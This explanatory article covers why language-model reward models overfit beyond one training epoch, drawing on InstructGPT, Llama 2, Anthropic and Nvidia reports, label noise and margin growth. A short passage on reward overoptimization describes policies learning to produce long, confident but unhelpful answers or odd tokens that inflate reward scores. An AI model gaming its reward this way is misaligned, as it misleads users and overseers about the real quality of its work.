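# Why language-model reward models overfit quickly, and the practice of training them for one epoch

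## How a reward model is trained from human comparisons

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score instead of text. The score should be higher the more people would prefer that response. Developers fit reward models to human comparisons, then use the scores to train or steer a second language model, such as the one behind a chatbot. Most developers train the reward model for only one epoch, or one full pass over the comparison data, because OpenAI in 2022 and Meta in 2023 both reported that further passes made it overfit. This is unusual in machine learning, where image classifiers, for example, routinely train for dozens of epochs and keep improving.

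### Where the reward model sits

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI systems toward goals that people can recognize but can't easily write down. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to summarizing Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied it to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), and produced InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT.

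InstructGPT began with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate such examples on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one prompt could yield as many as 36 comparisons. Each comparison consisted of the prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. OpenAI trained the reward model on these comparisons.

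The last stage trains the policy, which is the language model that people will actually use. The policy writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No human labels enter at this point, so the reward model's mistakes pass straight into the policy unless something holds it back. The usual brake is a penalty on drift. Stiennon and colleagues gave the policy this reward for a response y to a prompt x:

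R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy, π₀ is the supervised model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty in the second term. This KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that the supervised model would rarely write. It is used partly to keep the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use the scores. It draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights.

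RLHF is now only one part of training after pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places it between supervised fine-tuning and a newer kind of reinforcement learning in which a checker can verify the answer, as with many mathematics problems. Learned reward models remain useful where no such checker exists, such as when judging tone or helpfulness.

### A language model with one output

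An ordinary language model ends in an unembedding layer, which turns the network's final internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a small linear layer that has a single output, often called a head. The head typically takes the internal state at the last token as input, by which point the network has processed the whole prompt and response.

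Stiennon and colleagues initialized this head randomly and took the rest of the reward model's weights from their supervised model. The design was still in use in 2025, when *Nemotron-Cascade* described a reward model built from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 72 billion parameters, with a linear predictor on its last hidden layer. InstructGPT's reward model was much smaller, at 6 billion parameters, partly because training at 175 billion could be unstable. Even a model of that size has billions of parameters to adjust, using labels that each carry at most one bit of information.

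### The Bradley–Terry loss

Labelers never say what score a response should get, only which of two they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies the missing link. It assumes that each item i has a hidden positive strength pᵢ, and that a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), the formula becomes

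P(i preferred to j) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for scores that make the observed labels as probable as possible. That amounts to minimizing, on average over the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(score of the preferred response − score of the other)

The margin is the preferred response's score minus the other response's score. Suppose a reward model scores the preferred response 1.2 and the other 0.4. The margin is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.690, so the model assigns a probability of 69% to the labeler's choice. The loss is −ln 0.690, or about 0.371. If the labeler had picked the other response, the margin would be −0.8, the probability 0.310 and the loss 1.171.

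*OR Else* (2026) gives the loss when the two scores are equal as log 2, about 0.693. A reward model whose average loss on new comparisons is above 0.693 therefore does worse than one that gives every response the same score.

The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so a reward of 5 means nothing by itself. For convenience, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their finished model's scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that the Bradley–Terry model, a convenient approximation to messy judgments, does not imply that human values are literally scalar.

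### Steps, batches and schedules

Training changes the network's weights a little at a time. Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, write the basic update as

new weights = old weights − η · (average gradient of the loss over the batch)

The gradient is the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, so moving the weights against it, called a gradient step, lowers the loss. Each step averages the gradient over a small set of examples, called a batch, and the learning rate η sets how far the weights move. Reward models are generally trained with Adam or a variant, which rescales the gradient, but the same terms apply. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples, and training code normally shuffles the data before the next one.

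Each batch used to train InstructGPT's reward model contained all the comparisons from 64 prompts, so one epoch over the roughly 33,000 prompts was only about 500 gradient steps.

The learning rate rarely stays fixed during training. Many runs start with a warm-up, in which the rate rises from a low value to its peak, because large steps can destabilize a network while it is changing fast. The rate then falls, commonly along half a cosine wave, which drops slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses a typical recipe: one epoch, batches of 256, a peak rate of 0.00001 and a warm-up over the first 3% of training, followed by cosine decay. Ouyang and colleagues started at 0.000009 and used a cosine schedule to reduce the rate to a tenth of that.

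The learning-rate schedule complicates any comparison between one epoch and two. Under the InstructGPT schedule, a one-epoch run ends its first pass at 10% of the starting rate. If the same cosine is spread over two epochs, the rate is still at 55% when the first pass ends. A checkpoint saved halfway through the two-epoch run therefore differs from the model a one-epoch run would produce. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) avoided this problem by training separate models for one, two, four and eight epochs, each with its own complete schedule.

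### Held-out loss and held-out accuracy

A low loss on the training data doesn't show that a reward model has learned anything general, since a large network can memorize which response won each comparison. Developers therefore divide the comparisons into three splits. They train the model on the training split and use the validation split to make decisions such as what learning rate to use or when to stop. The test split should not be used for any of these decisions, because picking the model that does best on a set of comparisons makes its score on that set misleadingly high.

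In practice, researchers don't always distinguish between validation and test sets, and "held-out" can refer to either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reserved 10% of 100,000 comparisons as a "test set" and used it to compute what they called validation loss.

If comparisons from a single prompt are split between the training and test sets, the model could be tested on responses it saw in training. Ouyang and colleagues divided their data by user, so that no customer's prompts appeared in more than one split.

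Held-out loss is the average Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons not used in training. Held-out accuracy is the share of those comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score, so random guessing would give 50%. A pair in which the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4 counts as correct, as it would if the margin were 0.01 or 10. Because the loss depends on the size of the margin and accuracy doesn't, the two can move in different directions when labels are noisy.

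Reward models are unlikely to predict human preferences with accuracy near 100%, because labelers often disagree. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also divided the labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of labelers in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The 72.4% accuracy is close to the rate at which two labelers agreed, so there may be little room for improvement on data of this kind.

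### Why an optimum after one pass is unusual

Overfitting means that a model keeps getting better on its training data while it gets worse on new data from the same source. Deep networks mostly avoid this, although textbook statistics predicts it whenever a model has far more parameters than examples. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, note that the standard practice in much of the field is to train for as long as possible, because test performance usually keeps improving even after the network fits its training set perfectly. Goyal and colleagues, for example, trained their image classifiers for 90 epochs.

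Rice and colleagues studied an exception, networks trained to withstand deliberately distorted images. The networks' error on distorted test images fell to 43.2%, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. But the low point came shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped, so even where overfitting seriously hurts performance in image recognition, it can take a hundred passes through the data to set in.

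A closer parallel comes from online advertising. In *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2022) studied networks at Alibaba that predict whether a user will click on an item. Test performance rose through the first epoch and fell abruptly at the start of the second. Neither shrinking the network nor adding standard remedies such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training) removed the drop. Slower optimization and less sparse inputs weakened it but also reduced performance. The similarity to reward models is suggestive, but I would not rely on it heavily, because click predictors learn from enormous numbers of user and item IDs, most of them rare, whereas a reward model starts from a network that already handles language well.

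Language-model pretraining is a mixed precedent for training reward models for one epoch. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), developers of early large models mostly pretrained for a single epoch, and later studies found that repeating the data brought diminishing returns only after about four epochs. A single epoch made sense in pretraining because fresh text was plentiful, not because a second would have done harm.

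Judged by validation loss, supervised fine-tuning looks more like reward modeling, but the model's performance doesn't necessarily fall when that loss rises. O'Neill and colleagues found that validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose, yet the judged quality of the model's work held up through eight. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to reasoning problems, keeping the number of gradient steps fixed. Thirty-two epochs on 1,600 examples gave 39% average accuracy on hard benchmarks, compared with 17% for one epoch on 51,200 examples. Models trained on repeated examples kept improving even while their validation loss rose.

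So a rising held-out loss is not always a reason to stop training. In those experiments, though, the loss measured how well the model predicted particular reference texts, and a model can write a good answer without matching the reference word for word. A rising held-out loss is a stronger warning sign for a reward model, because a reward model is trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and held-out comparisons test almost exactly that.

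### Reward overfitting and reward overoptimization

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) distinguishes two failures with confusingly similar names, reward overfitting and reward overoptimization. Reward overfitting happens while the reward model is training. Its performance on held-out data gets worse as its training loss keeps falling. Reward overoptimization happens later, while the policy trains against a finished reward model. The policy's score keeps rising, but the true quality of its responses rises for a while and then falls.

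Held-out comparisons are enough to detect overfitting, but detecting overoptimization requires a separate measure of quality. Because human judgments are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labelers and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labeled by the larger one, then optimized policies against the smaller models using reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. Under both methods, the gold reward first rose and then declined as optimization went on.

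Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overfitting from overoptimization by what goes wrong with the measurement. In overfitting, training accuracy and held-out accuracy measure the same task on different data, and what the model learned from the training data fails to carry over to the held-out data. In overoptimization, the policy gets better at earning reward, but reward is an imperfect measure of usefulness. A policy might learn to write long, confident answers that score well but help nobody, or to repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

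The failures can occur separately. High held-out accuracy shows only that a reward model works on responses like those in its comparisons, and a policy trained hard to raise the model's score will move toward other kinds of responses.

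## What InstructGPT, Llama 2 and other developers reported

Most of the early evidence for one-epoch training is a sentence or two each in papers about building chatbots. OpenAI and Meta reported seeing reward models overfit. Other developers used one epoch as a precaution, or because it made their results easier to measure.

### InstructGPT's recipe

Ouyang and colleagues used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. They started from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public language-understanding datasets, and got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from their supervised model. They trained the reward model for one epoch with an initial learning rate of 0.000009.

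Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference to performance, but adding epochs quickly made the reward model overfit, with what Ouyang and colleagues called "obvious deterioration in the validation loss". Their validation set held 17,887 prompts, so chance is unlikely to explain a deterioration they called obvious.

The contrast between learning rate and epochs doesn't isolate the effect of repeating data, though. A 50% change in either direction gives a starting rate of 0.0000045 or 0.0000135. A second epoch doubles the number of gradient steps, and if the cosine schedule covers both epochs, it also doubles the learning rate summed over the run. A 50% higher rate raises that sum by only half. The result could therefore mean that repeating data does harm, or simply that too much training does. One epoch at double the rate, or two epochs at half the rate, would have helped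 to separate these explanations, but Ouyang and colleagues described neither run.

### Overfitting within a single pass

OpenAI's reward model also overfit within a single epoch. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had labelers rank several responses at once. This caused the overfitting because each response in a ranking of K appears in K−1 comparisons.

Suppose a labeler ranks nine responses from best to worst. This gives 36 comparisons, and each response appears in eight. The best response wins all eight of its comparisons, the worst loses all eight, and the middle one wins four and loses four.

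The 36 comparisons among nine ranked responses are largely redundant. If the labeler puts A above B and B above C, the comparison between A and C adds nothing. The eight comparisons between neighbors in the ranking fix the whole order, and the other 28 follow from them. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a full ranking carries at most about 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent labels could carry 36 bits.

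Ouyang and colleagues found that the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data when they treated every comparison as a separate training example and shuffled them all together. With this shuffling, the text of a response can appear in as many as eight batches during the epoch, and the prompt in as many as 36. By the response's eighth appearance, the network has already taken seven gradient steps on the same words. They reasoned that if a model tends to overfit after one epoch, repeating data within an epoch will have the same effect.

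This is not quite the same as training for extra epochs, because each of A's eight comparisons pairs it with a different response, and only A's text repeats. But a reward model scores each response separately, so a single high score for A would fit all eight labels. The network could reduce its training loss by learning to recognize A, without learning what the labeler liked about it.

### Keeping a prompt's comparisons together

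OpenAI's solution was to put all the comparisons from one prompt into the same batch, as a single element. The network scores each of the K responses once. The training code then computes the margin for every pair and averages the losses:

loss for one prompt = −[2 / (K(K−1))] · Σ log σ(score of the higher-ranked response − score of the lower-ranked one)

The sum runs over all pairs except ties, which Ouyang and colleagues dropped, so a batch of 64 prompts contained at most 64 × 36 = 2,304 comparisons. All of a prompt's comparisons contribute to the same gradient step, and the prompt doesn't appear again during that epoch.

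When two scores are equal, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with a strength of 1/2. In the nine-response example, suppose all 36 comparisons are grouped into one step early in training, when the scores are still close together. A receives eight upward pushes, which add up to 8 × 1/2 ÷ 36, or one ninth, after averaging over the comparisons. E receives four pushes up and four down, which cancel, so the step leaves its score roughly unchanged. If the comparisons were shuffled instead, E's eight pushes would come at different times, and each would give the network another chance to fit details of E's wording.

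Grouping also reduces computation by a factor of K−1, the number of times that shuffling would have reused each response. Making 36 comparisons separately, with two responses each, requires the network to process 72 responses, while grouping them requires only nine. Ouyang and colleagues give a smaller saving, 36 passes against nine, because they count one pass for each comparison.

They reported "much improved validation accuracy and log loss" from the change, but gave no figures with that statement. The improvement doesn't prove that repetition was the whole problem, because grouping changes other things too. With shuffled comparisons, a prompt with nine responses supplies 36 comparisons and a prompt with four supplies six, so the first has six times the influence. Averaging gives both prompts the same weight. Grouping can also greatly reduce the number of gradient steps. If each batch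 held 64 separate comparisons, one pass over InstructGPT's data would take between 3,100 and 18,700 steps, depending on how many responses the labelers ranked. With 64 prompts in each batch, it takes about 520.

Training for one epoch limits repetition only if each response appears once in that epoch. A developer who splits rankings into pairs and shuffles them can train on the same response eight times while reporting a single epoch. Balancing multiple comparisons per prompt is still a standard topic and has its own subsection in the 2026 edition of Lambert's textbook.

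### Llama 2

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), published a year later, described a family of open-weight language models and the chatbots Meta built from them. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses. Meta preferred this format mainly because it produced a greater variety of prompts, but it also avoided the repetition that comes from turning rankings into pairs. The project had much more data, with about 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected and another 1.5 million available from public datasets.

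Touvron and colleagues trained each Llama 2 reward model for one epoch, with 512 comparisons per batch. The learning rate rose over the first 3% of steps to a peak of 0.000005 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.00001 for smaller ones, then followed a cosine schedule down to a tenth of its peak. They chose one epoch because they had found in earlier experiments that training longer "can lead to over-fitting". They didn't report how many epochs they had tried, how large the models were or how far performance fell.

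Meta collected its annotations in weekly batches, so the "earlier experiments" may have used far fewer than the final total of more than a million comparisons. They therefore don't establish that reward models overfit even with that much data. Meta also made a weaker claim than OpenAI, writing only that longer training *can* cause overfitting.

Touvron and colleagues also trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of data, and accuracy was still improving when they had used all of it. With one epoch per run, a larger dataset means more gradient steps, and the extra steps evidently did no harm when they came with new comparisons. This makes it more likely that overfitting comes from repeating the data than from the amount of training itself.

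### Earlier use of one epoch

Researchers were training reward models for one epoch before InstructGPT. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built reward models from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Labelers read four continuations of a text, or four summaries, and picked the best. The researchers trained for one epoch "to avoid overfitting to the small amount of human data", about 5,000 judgments for the style tasks and 60,000 for summarization. They presented this as a precaution and reported no comparison with longer training.

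They applied the precaution strictly. In some experiments, labelers kept working while the policy trained, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times as new judgments came in. Each time, they discarded the old reward model, attached a new, randomly initialized head to the original language model and made one pass over all the labels collected so far. If they had continued training the same reward model, it would have trained on the earliest labels 20 times.

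OpenAI also trained its reward models for one epoch in its 2020 work on summarizing Reddit posts, but the paper doesn't explain why. The team tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, then kept the reward model that did best on validation data. It used several seeds because the order of the data and the random starting weights of the reward head both affected the results. A small difference between a single one-epoch run and a single two-epoch run could therefore come from the seed.

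At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models, which they called preference models, at seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They typically used a single epoch but gave a different reason, which was that it let their learning curves show how performance depends on dataset size.

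Every batch in the first epoch is new, so a model that is a quarter of the way through 100,000 comparisons has trained once on each of 25,000. If the learning rate is constant, as it was in these runs, that model is in much the same state as one trained on a dataset of 25,000 comparisons. A single run can therefore replace a series of runs on smaller datasets. This stops working in the second epoch, when further steps add no new comparisons. It would also fail under a cosine schedule, where a checkpoint saved partway through a run differs from the end of a shorter run. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset size.

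Anthropic sometimes trained preference models for more than one epoch. In 2021, its researchers fine-tuned them for one epoch on human comparisons of summaries but for four epochs on five sets of ethics questions, because the extra epochs improved performance. Most of the ethics questions, such as whether an action was morally acceptable, had a designated right answer. The loss and the kind of network were the same in both cases, and Bai and colleagues later reused this training setup.

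OpenAI and Anthropic did not arrive at the practice independently. Jeff Wu, Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown all co-wrote the 2019 paper. Wu and Christiano later co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, and Amodei and Brown co-wrote Anthropic's. Training for one epoch may have been a habit within this group before any of them had carefully measured the effect of more epochs.

### How the rule spread

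In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia trained reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Three to five annotators judged most pairs of responses, and the researchers removed pairs on which the judgments differed widely or averaged out to no clear preference. This left only 6,766 comparisons for training and 352 for validation.

They trained their Bradley–Terry models for one epoch because longer training caused overfitting: validation loss was much higher, and results were worse on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning. They noted that Zhu and colleagues had seen similar overfitting in *Iterative Data Smoothing*. With batches of 128, one epoch was only about 53 gradient steps, so a very large network was overfitting after very little training.

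In the same project, Wang and colleagues also trained regression reward models, which predict a numerical rating for each response, for two epochs, following earlier work. They tried two epochs for models that write out a justification before choosing a response, and saw little change from one. They also tried one, two and three epochs of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and found that two worked best. The learning rates they searched for DPO were a tenth of those for the reward models, so the extra epoch involved much smaller steps. Even so, the results suggest that the right number of epochs depends on the training method as well as the data.

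The one-epoch runs themselves differed widely in length:

| Reward model | Training data | Batch size | Peak learning rate | Approximate steps in one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | 5,000 four-way choices | 8 | 0.0000177 | 625 |
| OpenAI's summarization work, 6.7B model | 64,000 comparisons | 64 | 0.000005 | 1,000 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 33,207 ranked prompts | 64 prompts | 0.000009 | 520 |
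| Touvron and colleagues, 70B model | 1.4 million comparisons, plus public data | 512 | 0.000005 | 2,800 for Meta's data alone |
| Wang and colleagues | 6,766 comparisons | 128 | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 53 |

OpenAI's InstructGPT team, Meta and Nvidia all reported that reward models overfit when trained for more than one epoch, although their final runs ranged from about 53 steps to thousands. This pattern fits better with harm from repeated data than with overfitting after a fixed number of steps, because a fixed number would be unlikely to fall near the end of the first epoch in all three projects. The evidence is only rough, since developers usually try whole numbers of epochs, and a project whose best stopping point was 0.7 or 1.3 epochs might also have settled on one.

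### What the reports left out

Neither OpenAI's nor Meta's description of reward-model training includes the held-out loss after a second epoch, so readers can't tell whether two epochs were slightly or much worse than one.

It is also unclear what got worse. Ouyang and colleagues described the effect of extra epochs on validation loss but not on validation accuracy, which doesn't always change with it. Wang and colleagues reported a decline on RewardBench, which measures accuracy, but not its size. Later experiments, in 2025 and 2026, found that a second epoch sometimes helps.

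OpenAI and Meta also didn't say whether their longer runs stretched the cosine learning-rate schedule over all the epochs or restarted it for each one. A restart would have returned the learning rate to its peak just as the data began to repeat, which might have made a second epoch look worse than it would have under a stretched schedule.

### The supervised model that trained for 16 epochs

Ouyang and colleagues did not stop every model when its validation loss began to rise. Their supervised model overfit by that measure after one epoch, yet they trained it for 16. More epochs improved both the scores that the reward model gave its responses and the ratings that people gave them. They chose the final supervised models by reward-model score because it predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. (The policies in the reinforcement-learning stage started from separate supervised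 models, trained for two epochs.)

The two training runs were otherwise fairly similar. Both used a cosine schedule, and the 6-billion-parameter supervised model's starting learning rate of 0.00000965 was close to the reward model's 0.000009. The supervised model trained for 16 epochs on a smaller dataset, about 12,700 prompts, so its training repeated each example far more often. It also used dropout at a rate of 0.2, which may have made the repetition less harmful. The main difference was that OpenAI judged the supervised model by ratings of what it wrote and the reward model on held-out comparisons.

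A more demanding test of extra epochs would be to train policies against reward models trained for different numbers of epochs, then ask people which policy they preferred. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues made a similar comparison for model size. They found that 175-billion-parameter reward models could reach a lower validation loss, but 6-billion-parameter ones led to equally strong policies. A reward model with a lower validation loss therefore doesn't always produce a better policy. Their account of reward-model training doesn't include a similar comparison for a second epoch.

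## Noisy labels and margins that grow without limit

One proposed cause of reward overfitting is the combination of noisy human labels and the Bradley–Terry loss. This loss falls whenever the margin on a comparison grows, even if the reward model already orders that pair correctly. Because the labels are noisy, a model can fit all of them only by memorizing some. It can then keep lowering its training loss by enlarging its margins. Its margins on new comparisons tend to grow too, including on the many pairs it gets wrong.

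### The gradient never reaches zero

For a comparison with margin m, the Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(m), which equals log(1 + exp(−m)). Differentiating with respect to the margin gives

dL/dm = −exp(−m) / (1 + exp(−m)) = −σ(−m)

The size of this gradient is the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being the better one. It is 0.88 at a margin of −2, where the model is badly wrong, 0.5 at zero, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. The gradient shrinks quickly but never reaches zero, so training on a pair always pushes its margin up.

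Suppose a reward model orders every training pair correctly. Doubling all its scores would double every margin and lower the loss on every pair without changing any ranking. Because the scores can always be doubled again, no finite set of scores minimizes the loss, and the loss can approach zero only if the margins grow without limit. This proof applies to any model that can order all the pairs correctly and scale up its scores.

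If even one pair is scored in the wrong order, doubling the scores raises the loss on that pair, and as the scores keep growing, this increase eventually outweighs the reductions on other pairs. Soft labels, the idea behind label smoothing, also limit the margin. If a label gives the preferred response a 90% chance of winning, the best margin is log 9, or about 2.2. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead gets a finite optimum by adding a penalty that grows as the predicted probability nears 1.

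### What is proved, and for which models

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how gradient descent behaves when the loss has no finite minimum. They studied logistic regression, a linear model with the same loss, on separable data, meaning data that some choice of weights classifies perfectly. They proved that after t steps the weights are approximately

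w(t) ≈ ŵ · log t

Here ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, which leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes. The direction of the weights converges, but their length keeps growing. Training loss falls in proportion to 1/t. But if ŵ misclassifies even one validation example, validation loss eventually rises at least in proportion to log t, because the model gets that example wrong by a growing margin.

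The theorem applies directly to the last layer of a reward model. The head computes each score as w · h + b, where h is the final internal state. The margin is therefore w · (h₁ − h₂), where h₁ is the state for the preferred response and h₂ is the state for the other. A developer who froze the rest of the network and trained only the head would be doing logistic regression on the differences h₁ − h₂.

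Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a network that the theorem doesn't cover, an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The length of the last layer's weights roughly doubled. They concluded that developers should use validation error, not validation loss, to decide when to stop training.

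*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to linear networks of any depth. Reward models are far from meeting these assumptions, since they are nonlinear and developers usually train them with Adam, which Soudry and colleagues showed can converge to a different direction from plain gradient descent.

Timing is a bigger difficulty, because logarithmic growth is slow. Going from 500 steps to 1,000, roughly the ends of InstructGPT's first and second epochs, raises log t by only 11%, which seems too little to cause an obvious deterioration. Margins might grow faster in a reward model, because Adam can turn small gradients into sizable steps and every layer is changing. But the theorem only describes what happens eventually, so it doesn't predict deterioration by the second epoch.

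### Where the growth appears in reward models

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, looked for this growth in reward models built from Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The length of the head's weights stayed close to its starting value of 1. In the two 3-billion-parameter models they tracked, the gap between internal states, h₁ − h₂, grew steadily during training and became more uneven, with a long tail of very large gaps. The network can therefore enlarge its margins by moving the two responses' internal states apart, even if the head barely changes.

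Hong and colleagues argue that uneven internal states are the main reason reward models generalize poorly. To test this, they added a penalty that pushes the scores in each batch to sum to zero. It made the internal states more uniform, and their 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on complex comparisons rose by more than five percentage points. But when Xie, Bai and colleagues tried the penalty on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in *When Distance Distracts* (2025), the model averaged 72.23% on RewardBench with the penalty and 72.25% without it. There is good evidence that the gaps grow, but it is less clear how much harm this does.

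### How held-out loss can rise while accuracy stays the same

Take a reward model that orders 70% of unseen pairs correctly, and suppose for simplicity that every margin has the same size m. The margin is +m on the pairs it gets right and −m on the rest, so its held-out loss is

0.7 · log(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.3 · log(1 + exp(m))

| Size of every margin | Probability given to the higher-scoring response | Held-out accuracy | Held-out loss |
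|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 70% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 70% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 95% | 70% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 99% | 70% | 1.51 |

The loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.85, where the model's predicted probability matches its 70% accuracy. Beyond a margin of about 1.8, the loss is higher than the 0.69 of a model that gives every response the same score, even though accuracy is still 70%. At large margins, each extra unit of margin adds about 0.3 to the loss because the model gets 30% of pairs wrong.

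Loss can rise while accuracy improves. If accuracy went from 70% to 72% as the margins grew from 2 to 3, the loss would increase from 0.73 to 0.89.

When inflated margins are the only problem, dividing all the scores by about 3.5 would shrink margins of 3 back to 0.85 and restore a loss of 0.61 without changing any ranking. This suggests a test for a reward model whose loss has risen after a second epoch. If dividing all its scores by a single constant brings the loss back down, the model was only overconfident; otherwise, it has lost some of its ability to tell good responses from bad ones.

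### How noisy the labels are

Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, who supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, the researchers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

An agreement rate of 72.6% doesn't mean that 27.4% of the labels are wrong. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each labeler independently misses it with probability e. Two labelers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

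(1 − e)² + e² = 0.726

which gives an e of about 0.16. About one label in six would then be an error, and a perfect reward model would match 84% of the labels.

Alternatively, labelers might always agree on clear comparisons and choose at random on the rest. In that case, 55% of comparisons would be labeled at random, and no reward model could match more than 72.6% of new labels. InstructGPT's reward model, at 72.4%, would be nearly as accurate as possible under this assumption but well short of that under the other. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine where.

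Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyze two similar kinds of noise, random mistakes and uncertainty when two responses are close in quality. They cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic, are noisy.

Noise makes some labels contradict what a good model would predict. A reward model can fit such a label only by memorizing something peculiar to that comparison, such as an odd phrase in one response. This memorization doesn't help with new comparisons.

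### Why memorizing takes few exposures

Reward models have far more capacity than they need to memorize their labels. InstructGPT had 33,207 ranked prompts, and each ranking contained at most 18.5 bits. The rankings therefore contained at most about 614,000 bits in total, and the reward model had nearly 10,000 parameters for each bit.

With a small dataset, the head alone might be able to fit every label. If the vectors h₁ − h₂ are linearly independent, some choice of head weights gives every comparison a positive margin, whatever the labels are. The vectors can be independent only if there are at least as many dimensions as comparisons. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 reward models met this condition, with 6,766 training comparisons and internal states of 8,192 dimensions. In practice, a language model's internal states cluster in a limited region, so a perfect fit through the head alone could require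 very large weights.

Capacity doesn't guarantee speed, but a large network can also memorize quickly. One plain gradient step on a single comparison raises its margin by roughly

η · σ(−m) · ‖∇m‖²

where η is the learning rate and ∇m is the gradient of the margin with respect to all the weights. The last factor adds up small contributions from billions of weights, so one step can move the margin noticeably. The label is also an easy target, because it asks only that the margin have the right sign. A supervised model that memorizes a reference answer has to reproduce hundreds of tokens.

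### Patterns before exceptions

Networks usually learn consistent patterns before they memorize exceptions, and the Bradley–Terry gradient may explain why. Suppose that in each of 1,000 comparisons, one response answers the question and the other dodges it. Labelers prefer the answer in 800 cases and the dodge in 200. At the start, all the margins are near zero, so every comparison contributes a gradient of about 0.5. For the shared feature, answering the question, these contributions add up to about 400 in one direction and 100 in the other. A detail that occurs in only one comparison gets a single contribution of about 0.5, so the network learns the shared feature much faster.

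The balance changes as the margins grow. When the shared feature contributes a margin of log 4, about 1.39, the 800 ordinary comparisons push with a strength of 0.2 each, and the 200 exceptions push back with 0.8 each. Each side totals 160, so the shared feature stops growing. Each comparison also pushes on the details peculiar to it, and the exceptions now do so four times as hard as the ordinary comparisons. If the network memorizes the exceptions, they stop pushing back, and the margins on all 1,000 comparisons can grow again.

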